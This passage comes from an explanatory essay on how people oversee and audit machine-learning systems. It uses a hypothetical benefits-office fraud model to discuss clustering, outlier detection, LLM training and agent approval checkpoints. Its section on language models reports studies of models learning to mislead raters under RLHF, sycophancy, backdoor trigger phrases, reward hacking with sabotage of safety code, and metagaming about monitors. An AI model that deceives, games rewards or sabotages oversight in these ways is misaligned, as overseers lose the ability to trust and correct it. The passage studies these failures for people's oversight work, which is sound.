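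Their diagnoses were less uniform. With one design, 1.2% of blood-cell images got different answers from different models. With another, 50% of breast ultrasounds did. A case counted as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagreed with the rest, so the 50% figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it was. Still, a hospital normally installs one model, so some patients' diagnoses would depend on a random number drawn before training began.

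The study also found that stability can improve along with accuracy. When a larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, the share of stable cases rose by 12.8 percentage points. More accurate models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer cases where their outputs can differ. Where the larger network was no more accurate, as on X-rays, stability hardly changed overall.

An operator could train several models and send a person the cases on which the models disagree. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) show that this catches errors a single model would miss, but warn that models can agree and all be wrong. If "online" is the easier pattern to learn, all 50 of the office's models might learn it. They would then agree about every online claimant whose employer had confirmed the income,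 and no caseworker would see those claimants' files.

### "People chose the labels, so people control the rule"

The usual reassurance about label-trained systems is that people supplied the answers and therefore remain in charge of the rule. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People chose the label of every training example.
2. Training fits the model to those labels.
3. The labels fix what the fitted model does with every input.
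4. Whoever fixes what a model does with every input controls its rule.
5. So the people who chose the labels control the rule.

The claim that people chose the labels is true of the benefits office. It is less clearly true of the health algorithm, where someone chose cost as the label but the amounts came from billing records. Training does fit the model to the labels, if imperfectly. The argument fails at the third step, because labels constrain the model only on the labelled examples. The office's three settings fit those examples equally well but treat the new claimant differently. The fourth step is also doubtful, since controlling a decision seems to require some idea of what is being decided, and an investigator who closed a file years ago wasn't thinking about online forms.

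Labels roughly control what the model does with cases similar to the labelled ones, which is why label-trained systems work at all. But it isn't obvious which cases count as similar. For example, an online claim that the employer confirmed resembles the frauds because it arrived online and the honest claims because the employer confirmed it. The operator would already have to know the rule to know which resemblance counts.

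### How far more varied labels help

A better reply is that the office should label more varied claims, which works in the example. Suppose investigators examine 50 online claims with confirmation and find them all honest. The average loss of the "online" setting rises from 0.018 to 0.084, while that of the "unconfirmed" setting does not change, so training now strongly favours the "unconfirmed" setting. A single such claim would have raised the loss only to 0.019, a difference that could easily have no effect on a training run that stops early.

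It matters that the new labels are different, not just more numerous. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates the probability that an irrelevant yes/no feature would match all n positive examples by luck. If the feature is equally likely to be present or absent, this probability is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 16 for five frauds, 1 in 512 for ten and practically zero for 300. Examples of honest claims rule out further coincidences. But "online" matched the office's 300 frauds because of how claims reached the office in those years, not by luck, so another 3,000 labels from the same years would show the same pattern.

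Even a varied set of labels cannot cover every kind of claim when there are many features. Two yes/no features give four kinds of claim. The original labels covered two of these, so four possible yes/no rules fit the labels perfectly. Each additional unlabelled kind would double the number of such rules. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 kinds of claim, and 3,000 labels can cover at most 0.3% of them.

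This count overstates the problem, because training tends to favour fairly simple rules rather than picking at random among those that fit, and most of the million kinds of claim will never turn up. The medical-imaging results suggest that whatever makes a model more accurate also makes its decisions less arbitrary. Varied labels can therefore greatly narrow the gap for common kinds of claim. They help least with unusual households, because their claims are rare in the files, yet a wrong inquiry may hurt these households just as much.

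The office also cannot calculate how much of the gap is left. Strandburg observes that no computational metric exists for how well a model will handle cases unlike its training data, because that depends on cases nobody has seen yet. If the office starts taking claims by telephone next spring, its model will score them from the first day, even though none of its labels will be for phone claims.

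## Systems that form their own categories: what can be checked without labels

A system trained without labels works only from the features of each claim, whether the claim arrives by telephone or on paper. People sometimes say that such a system defines its own categories, or even its own model, which is true in a narrow sense that the arithmetic of the common methods makes clear.

### Grouping claims

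K-means clustering divides cases into k groups, where k is a number that a person picks. The best grouping is the one with the lowest total

J = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum runs over the cases x in group j, μⱼ is the group's centre (the average of its cases), and ‖x − μⱼ‖² is the squared distance from a case to that centre. A low J means the cases lie close to the centres of their groups. Unlike the formula for fitting a label-trained model, J does not use right answers.

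The software typically starts with k cases picked at random as centres. It puts every case in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until no case changes group. A new case then joins the group with the nearest centre.

Suppose the office wants to sort four claimants into two groups, using their income and how late they filed their last income report:

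| Claimant | Income (thousands) | Days late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 |
| B | 21 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 3 |
| D | 41 | 31 |

If the software starts with A and B as the centres, C joins A, because it is 20 from A and 33 from B, and D joins B. The centres then move to (30, 2.5) and (31, 30.5), no claimant changes group, and the software stops. The prompt claimants, A and C, are in one group and the late claimants, B and D, are in the other, with J = 401. Splitting them by income, into {A, B} and {C, D}, would give J = 785.

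Now suppose the office records lateness in weeks. The difference between A and B drops from 28 to 4, while the incomes stay the same. J is almost unchanged for the split by lateness, at 400, but falls to 17 for the split by income, so k-means puts A with B and C with D.

A fifth claimant has an income of 22,000 and filed three days late. This person falls in the prompt group if lateness is measured in days, and in the low-income group if it is measured in weeks. If the office then decides to scrutinize the low-income group more closely, the choice of unit determines whether this claimant is included. The office has no label that could show which grouping is right, and it isn't clear that either is wrong.

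Analysts often remove the units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Here that makes J almost equal for the two splits, at 3.995 for the split by lateness and 4.005 for the split by income. If D had filed 32 days late instead of 31, the split by income would have the lower J, and A would be grouped with B instead of C. Real data rarely balance this finely. But dividing by the standard deviation still means deciding that a typical difference in income matters as much as a typical difference in lateness, and the office may have no reason to believe that.

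The starting centres can also affect the result. With lateness measured in days, software that starts from A and C ends with the split by income, even though that split's J is almost twice as high. It stops there because each claimant is already closest to the centre of their own group. A common remedy is to try several starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest J.

### Scoring unusual claims

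An outlier score measures how far a case lies from the others. In a classic version that *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) describes, the score is the distance to the case's k-th nearest neighbour, and a person again picks k.

Suppose two more people claim, E with an income of 90,000 and F with 91,000, both 60 days late. With k = 1, E and F each score 1 because they are close to each other, while A, B, C and D each score 20, so the two most unusual claims look the most ordinary. With k = 2, E and F score 57 and 58, and the other four score 28. Two fraudsters who copied the same forged documents might look like E and F, so a careless choice of k could hide them.

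*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) sorts anomaly detectors into three families. Density-based methods estimate p(x), how probable a case x is, and use −log p(x) as the score, so improbable cases score high. Reconstruction-based methods train a network to compress each case and rebuild it as r(x). The score is ‖r(x) − x‖², which is large for cases that the network rebuilds badly. Boundary-based methods draw a boundary around the normal cases and flag whatever falls outside.

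None of these scores measures fraud. Ding and colleagues distinguish "semantic" anomalies, such as frauds and faults, from cases that merely deviate statistically. *FairOD* (2020) points out that detectors look for statistical minorities in the hope that unusual cases are risky, so they tend to flag members of social minorities too. In its illustration, the minority's outlier scores rise as the majority grows relative to it. The grandmother who has taken in four children belongs to a very small minority of claimants, so her score would be high for the same reason.

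### Learned representations

Pictures and text don't come with ready-made columns like income and lateness, so engineers train a neural network to turn each input into a list of numbers, called a learned representation. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes how several well-known networks learn theirs. To train SimCLR, engineers make two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, blurring it and changing its colours. They then adjust the network's weights so that copies of the same picture get similar lists and copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. Engineers train CLIP in a similar way, using pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet.

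Nobody labelled the pictures "truck" or "fish" for either network, although people did write CLIP's texts. Engineers can measure how similar two inputs are by multiplying the inputs' lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They can then cluster the inputs, look for outliers, or fit a small classifier to a few labelled examples. A system with such a classifier combines a part trained on labels with a network trained without them.

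### What people still choose

In all three methods, the computer works out the centres, scores or weights from the data, and nobody tells it which cases belong to which category. In this sense the system defines its own model. But a computer sets the weights of a label-trained model too, and in both kinds of system people make choices that can change the result completely:

| What people choose | What depends on it |
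|---|---|
| Features | If the office leaves out lateness, it can group claimants only by income |
| Units | Days give a split by lateness, weeks a split by income |
| Distance | Squaring the differences lets one large difference outweigh several small ones |
| Number of groups or neighbours | E and F look the most ordinary with one neighbour and the most unusual with two |
| Threshold | The office flags 500 claims because it has staff for 500, whether 50 or 2,000 are fraudulent |

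When a network learns a representation, people also choose which changes to a picture should leave it "the same". Engineers who alter the colours during training teach the network that colour matters little, which would be a mistake in a system that needs colour to grade fruit.

K-means returns only numbered groups, and people name them. An analyst who looks at the members of one group may call it "low-income". The name can suggest more than the calculation supports, especially if a caseworker later reads "high-risk" on a file and treats the label as a finding.

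### Can the data settle the choice?

An operator might hope that some method simply finds the groups that are really there. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet three modest-looking conditions at once. The methods in question take the distances between cases and return a single division into groups. In plain words, the conditions are:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups.
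- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Richness guarantees that some set of distances puts every claimant in a group alone. Consistency means that increasing any of those distances still leaves everyone alone. Richness also guarantees a second set of distances that sorts the same claimants into two pairs. Multiplying the second set by a large enough number makes every distance in it exceed the corresponding distance in the first. Scale invariance requires the result to still be two pairs, but consistency requires everyone to be alone, so the three conditions contradict each other.

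A method can meet any two of the conditions. K-means with k fixed at two fails richness, since it can never return three groups. A rule that joins any claims less than 10 apart fails scale invariance, because doubling every distance can split a group.

Kleinberg's theorem takes the distances as given, so it doesn't cover the change from days to weeks, which shrinks one feature and leaves the other unchanged. The difficulty he identified therefore remains even after an office has settled its features, units and distance measure.

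Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg set up the problem, in particular from his consistency condition. Pulling a group together and pushing it away from others should make people more confident in that grouping, but it may also create a different grouping that is better still. In their example, six groups move so that they form three obvious clumps, but Kleinberg's condition requires the method to keep returning six.

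They therefore restate the conditions for measures that score a given grouping rather than methods that pick one. Consistency then requires only that the score not get worse when the groups become tighter and farther apart, even if another grouping's score improves more. The conditions are compatible in this form. One measure that meets them takes a member of each group as its centre, divides every other case's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages the ratios. It uses the centres that give the lowest average, and a lower score is better.

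This is a good answer to Kleinberg, but it doesn't help the office choose between days and weeks. On this measure, the split by lateness scores 0.58 in days and the split by income scores 0.20 in weeks, so weeks look better. Years look better still, at 0.05, because lateness in years is so small that it barely affects the score. Tight, separate groups score better, and an analyst can get them by choosing units that shrink an inconvenient feature until it has almost no effect.

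*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that versions of all three conditions can hold together if the method can return groups within groups. If a group tightens into two distinct halves, the method can report the halves and keep the whole. Infinitely many methods meet these conditions, and many of them contradict each other, but all of them pick out clusters that are far enough from everything else. An operator could therefore reasonably trust a very well-separated group more than a marginal one, though claimants' incomes and habits probably don't fall into many well-separated groups.

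### Choosing a detector in practice

Experiments on outlier detection used to be just as discouraging. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined eight algorithms with various settings to get 297 candidate detectors, then tried to pick a good one for each of 39 datasets without using labels. They used the known outliers only to grade the result. Three selection strategies designed for this task did no better than picking at random. Four strategies that relied on agreement among the candidates beat random choice, but did no better than using the strongest algorithm in the pool.

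More recent results are better. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a detector for abnormal machine sounds. Choosing one using known anomalies improved performance by 3.58 percentage points over choosing at random. Using only the variation in the scores of normal recordings improved it by 2.40 points. Methods that construct artificial anomalies did better than this, and the best of them also beat choosing with real anomalies.

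So it is sometimes possible to choose well without examples of what one is looking for. But these methods start from recordings of normal operation, and some also need labels describing the recordings. A benefits office can't assume that unexamined claims are honest, and if it uses claims that investigators have cleared, the investigators' findings are labels.

Ding and colleagues tested 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets and found that the leading ones are now networks already trained by someone else, with no settings for the user to tune. Some of the choices in the table are then built into the system instead of being left to the operator. One such network, FoMo-0D, learned from artificial datasets whose outliers came from the same distribution as the normal cases but with more spread. If the office used this network, it would be relying on a definition of "unusual" chosen by the people who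 designed those datasets.

Ding and colleagues also report that label-trained methods did significantly better on their benchmarks than methods without labels. They kept only datasets in which a label-trained classifier could separate the anomalies reasonably well, which favors the label-trained methods, but training on labels would probably help even without this selection.

### Right for the wrong reasons

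The office's label-trained model could learn shortcuts from the way claims arrived, and models trained without labels can learn shortcuts too. Kauffmann's group calls these Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended gestures. The group published its study of them in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and the 2024 preprint describes two main cases.

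For the first, the researchers took PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions, and fitted a classifier to distinguish chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. The negative images came from two sources. The classifier correctly identified all those from the American National Institutes of Health, but wrongly labelled 40% of those from a more varied collection on GitHub as positive. The test included only 25 negatives from GitHub, so the 40% is about ten images and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

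To find the cause, the team traced the similarity between pairs of pictures back to the parts of each that produced it. PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID patients as similar because of text printed on the images, which made it hard for the classifier to tell the GitHub collection's positives from its negatives. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the researchers work, says in its summary *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP. CLIP is trained to match pictures to their captions, and text in a picture often helps with that.

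Training without labels may not be the only cause. Every COVID image came from GitHub and most of the negatives did not, so an image's source was also a good clue to its label. The preprint reports no fully label-trained X-ray model for comparison, but it does report one for photographs of trucks, where CLIP relied partly on a logo in the corner of garbage truck pictures. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% for a classifier built on CLIP, but only from 83.8% to 83.2% for a label-trained network of the same design.

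The second case is a detector of manufacturing defects. It compares a photograph of a product, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good products, and gives a high score if the photograph differs greatly from even the most similar ones. Across five product categories, it missed 4% of the defective items. The researchers then simulated a routine change, replacing the program that shrinks the photographs to a standard size with a better one that smooths the edges. After this change, the detector missed 26%.

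The scores had depended partly on very fine detail, much of it in the irrelevant background. The better program smoothed that detail away, so every score fell and many defective items dropped below the threshold, even though the detector was unchanged and the photographs had improved. The size of the decline also depended on how distance was measured. On F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms where 1 is perfect, the detector fell from 0.92 to 0.80, while a version that added up plain differences instead of squared ones fell from 0.93 to 0.74.

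A test on known defects would not have revealed either detector's weakness in advance. In the group's 2020 paper, one detector gave a defective bottle a higher anomaly score than a good one 95% of the time. But for a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the high score came from fine details near the edge, because the network rebuilt the contamination more easily than the normal pattern around it. According to the paper, such errors come mainly from the detectors' structure, so more data wouldn't necessarily help. A representative set of anomalies is also hard to assemble, according to the paper, so a test on a few labelled ones can make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

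A flawed representation can affect every system built on it. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 networks that produce representations of tissue images. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and BIFOLD reports that an image's source hospital could be predicted from the representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

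Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, examined how far this affects diagnoses. They trained classifiers on labelled slides, using increasingly strong correlations between diagnosis and hospital, and tested them on slides where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy generally fell as the training correlation grew stronger, although classifiers built on two of the six representations lost little accuracy on one breast-cancer dataset.

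The hospital test is useful to an operator because it requires only a record of where each slide came from, not diagnoses. The benefits office could likewise check whether its groups or scores vary with nationality or with filing online, without knowing who committed fraud. Finding such a pattern would not prove that it led to wrong decisions, but the office would know where to look for errors.

### A standard of correctness is not a readable rule

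Labels provide a standard of correctness, but a rule learned without them can still be readable. When lateness is measured in days, the k-means rule for the claimants amounts to "anyone more than about 16 or 17 days late goes in the late group". When it is measured in weeks, the rule becomes "anyone with an income below about 30,500 goes in the low-income group". A clerk could apply either rule by hand. But nobody can say whether the clerk has sorted a claimant correctly unless the office first states what the groups are for and finds some way to check.

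A deep network trained on labels has the opposite problem. The office can report that the network agrees with investigators on 96% of held-out claims, which is a real test even if some of the labels are wrong, but no one can read the network's rule from its millions of weights. A spam filter with a handful of weights and a set of labelled emails has both a readable rule and a standard to check it against, while a representation that a deep network learned without labels has neither. Even simple methods can be hard to read, since most readers could not follow a k-means rule with 200 features and 50 groups.

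An office without labels can start to build a standard by investigating claims and recording each finding as a label. If investigators examine the 500 claims the system flagged as most unusual and find fraud in 40, the office learns that 8% of the flagged claims were fraudulent. It still doesn't know how much fraud the system missed among the other 9,500 claims. To estimate that, investigators would have to examine a random sample of those claims.

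## Language models and agents: systems trained with and without human labels

An office that investigates the claims its system flagged and keeps the findings as labels has begun to mix training that uses human labels with training that doesn't. Companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mix the two from the start. They train a model in several stages, and people contribute something different at each one, so neither "trained on labels" nor "trained without labels" describes the result.

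### Predicting text

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. For a text of T tokens, training makes this quantity small:

−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Pretraining uses the same loss, −ln(p), as the office's fraud model, but p is now the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, instead of to the investigator's verdict. If a case file reads "the claimant moved house twice last year", then "year" is the correct token after "last", and nobody has to label it. The standard of correctness is therefore what people tend to write, which may be neither true nor what a benefits office ought to do.

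People still choose the training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of it. The sources include web pages collected since about 2013, private datasets, ChatGPT conversations (subject to users' privacy settings), and material generated by earlier OpenAI models. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token. Developers can filter such a collection and read samples from it, and the public gets a description of its categories.

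### Written answers and ratings

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". For GPT-6 Astra, the company also had experienced professionals create examples of office work. A person can read and dispute any of these examples, as they could an investigator's verdict. Like the verdicts, the examples constrain a model only on the cases they cover.

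Comparing two answers takes less work than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

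This is the same curve the spam filter uses. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Anthropic still hires people for "preference selection", according to its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its staff can inspect each choice, but a choice records only which answer the rater preferred. The reward model is a learned rule that scores answers no rater saw.

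A developer can also replace the rater with another language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles in plain English and had a model judge which of two answers fitted a principle better. People can read the principles and any single judgment, but the model again uses a learned rule to apply the principles to the next pair. Anthropic now says its later training stages aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a published document, Claude's constitution.

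### Rewards a computer can check

For some tasks a program can do the rating, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running the model's code against a set of tests. People supply the problems and the checking program. They can read the program line by line, which makes it the part of the process most like a written rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

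Even when people can read a checker, the model may not learn what the checker's author wanted. OpenAI now measures "metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company also combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval. A developer can look up their relative weights, like the benefits office's threshold, but the effect of changing a weight is harder to calculate in advance than the effect of changing the threshold.

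All of this applies to the developer, but a benefits office that buys access to a model sees almost none of it. Summaries for outsiders in the style of *The Batch* don't help much either. *Behold Mythos!*, an overview of Anthropic's June release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Training on what raters approve

If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing one, training on their ratings may produce convincing answers rather than correct ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes per answer and ten per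 program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from general chat ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The reward for programming was based on how students in a pilot study had checked each program, which was with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. After training, wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, and the code was harder to read. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

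Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the original study's code. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the story. Both models therefore had little information to use except how an argument sounded. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the first set-up in the table with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

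The critics blame the missing text for the original result, but their own control experiment complicates this explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. The change of model may therefore explain part of the difference. The critics did not repeat the study with human judges or re-run the programming task. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, though the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect on that task.

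Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories and that real raters have no time to check long documents. This reply defends a narrower claim than the original. The question-answering results are weak evidence about well-built RLHF, but they fit a situation that a benefits office could easily create, in which raters can't open the employer's records and so reward a summary that sounds right.

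In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased unverified claims, weasel words and other misleading language. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, alongside other changes. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and users in the trial had liked it, but some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

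### Lessons that spread beyond their subject

Raters can judge every training answer correctly and still not foresee how training on the full set will change a model's behavior. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the figure was about 6%.

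In a control experiment, the team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. The model trained on these examples showed no such change, although someone who inspected only the code would have found the two training sets identical. The team also trained a model on insecure code paired with a trigger phrase and safe code paired with ordinary requests. That model gave harmful answers about half the time when the phrase appeared and almost never otherwise, so an operator who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

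Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Training with automatically checked rewards can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of later trials it also tried to sabotage code for safety research. Misalignment can be easy to reverse once somebody notices it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples.

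Sometimes an operator could not tell what a model will learn by reading its training examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a teacher trained on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Nearly 10% of that student's answers to open questions were harmful or hostile, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

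The team explained the effect by proving that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at least not away from them. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that it was also fragile in other ways, as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

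This limits the worry about models that learn from other models' output. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. If Astra's starting weights were new, it probably could not have picked up a problem from those models in this particular way. A company that fine-tunes a copy of a model on that model's output has more reason for concern, and its staff could read every example without finding the problem.

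### One instruction, many steps

A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person uses it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database, browser or payment system, and to software that lets it take one step after another towards a goal.

Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to compare a claim with the employer's records and open an inquiry if the incomes don't match. The agent searches the records, finds someone with the same name, and notes that this person earns 6,000 more than the claimant declared. It then writes a summary, opens the inquiry, suspends the payments and drafts a letter. From the second step on, the agent's input includes its own earlier output, so the summary may accurately describe the wrong person's income.

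The fraud model gave each claim one score, and the office could compare scores with labels. With an agent, the office would have to check a sequence of steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. If every step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent and never corrected, the agent completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time. This figure may be too low, because real agents can detect their mistakes, for example when the two addresses differ. But they can also build on a mistake and pass it on. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order too much or too little stock.

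The agent's actions can also become data for later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes this as a loop from data to model to agent to action and back to new data. If the agent writes "income discrepancy" in the claimant's file, another agent may treat the note as an established fact next month.

It can be hard to say which step was the decision. The agent arguably decided the case when it picked the wrong record, long before it opened the inquiry. Solozobov calls this "decision diffusion". He lists six kinds of evidence that an organisation needs to reconstruct a decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. He judges that a system of written rules supplies five of the six by design and an agent supplies none. He bases this on his own analysis of system designs, without measurements. "None"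 seems too harsh, because software can log every search the agent runs, although someone would still have to work out which of forty entries mattered.

### Where Singapore places the approval

IMDA's framework, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents as guidance for organisations, starts from the view that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale. It therefore recommends human approval at selected checkpoints:

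- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

In the benefits office, this would probably require a caseworker's approval after the summary is written and before payments are suspended. That is a sensible time for a check, because nobody has lost money yet. But the error happened earlier, when the agent searched the records, and a search is neither irreversible nor unusual. The caseworker can catch the error only if the request for approval shows which record the agent used.

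IMDA advises companies to keep such requests short and clear instead of sending long logs. But if the agent writes the request, it chooses which evidence about its own proposal to include and which to leave out. Wen's experiments, despite their flaws, suggest a reason for caution here. The office could reduce the problem by having ordinary software attach the original record to every request. IMDA also suggests letting a person edit the agent's plan before it starts a complicated task, which could catch a bad search before the agent carries it out.

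IMDA recommends some limits that do not depend on approval, such as giving an agent only the tools and data it needs and having it follow a written procedure instead of inventing its own steps. A limit's effect also depends on how the office imposes it. If the office only instructs the agent to ask before suspending payments, the agent may fail to ask, which IMDA lists as a risk. If the payment system blocks any suspension without a caseworker's code, the caseworker is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, regardless of what the model learned.

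### The case for plain language

There is a good argument that language models can be easier to supervise than the fraud model, although the findings on training suggest otherwise. The office's 3,000 labels could not show whether online filing or a missing confirmation was the reason for suspicion. With a language model, the office can write "Do not treat online filing as grounds for an inquiry." Caseworkers, claimants and judges can read that sentence and object to it before the system handles any claims, which restores much of what Strandburg values in a regulation. The office can also change the rule in minutes. When GPT-4o began flattering people, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night, before it had finished restoring the old version.

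The argument holds for the intended rule, which people can state more precisely in words than in any practical number of labels. They can also give their reasons, which the labels left out. The argument holds for procedures that ordinary software enforces too, but it doesn't establish that a model follows what is written. OpenAI's published guidelines, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery when the company trained GPT-4o to flatter. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the constitution's requirement to obey certain absolute limits even if the model considers them unethical. Criticising a rule is different from breaking it, but a developer evidently can't assume that a model has learned a document as written.

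A written rule makes some violations easier to find. The office could take 200 old claims, copy each one, changing only whether the claimant filed online or on paper, and run both versions through the system several times. If the online versions lead to more inquiries, the system is breaking the rule, and the office can tell without knowing which of the 200 claimants committed fraud.

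## What an audit can establish, by the kind of access the auditor has

The test with 200 copied claims can show that the system treats online claims differently, but not whether it was right about any of those 200 people or how many of next year's claims it will get wrong. People use "audit" for all of these checks, so an office could truthfully say that its system had passed an audit after running only the easiest one.

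An auditor is a person who examines the system as a whole, from inside or outside the organisation. Readers can judge an audit better if the auditor says which of these questions it addressed:

- Was this decision right?
- How often is the system wrong?
- What rule does it follow?
- What will it do with inputs nobody has tried yet?

Different people usually carry out different kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching whether a tool gets worse over many patients. A third kind, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.

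How far an auditor gets also depends on what the organisation lets them see. For the benefits office, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Access | Was this decision right? | How often is the system wrong? | What rule does it follow? | What will it do with new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | Yes, if someone investigates the claim | No | No | No |
| Logs of past decisions | No, only what the system did and when | Only if someone also investigates a random sample | Patterns in the claims people made | Only for claims like past ones |
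| Labels and training data | Only for labelled claims, if the labels are right | Yes, for claims like the labelled ones | What people wanted, and which shortcuts were possible | Which kinds of claim the model never met |
| Free querying | No, but shows which details would change the decision | No, without true answers to compare | Tests one suspicion at a time | Yes, for every input the auditor tries |
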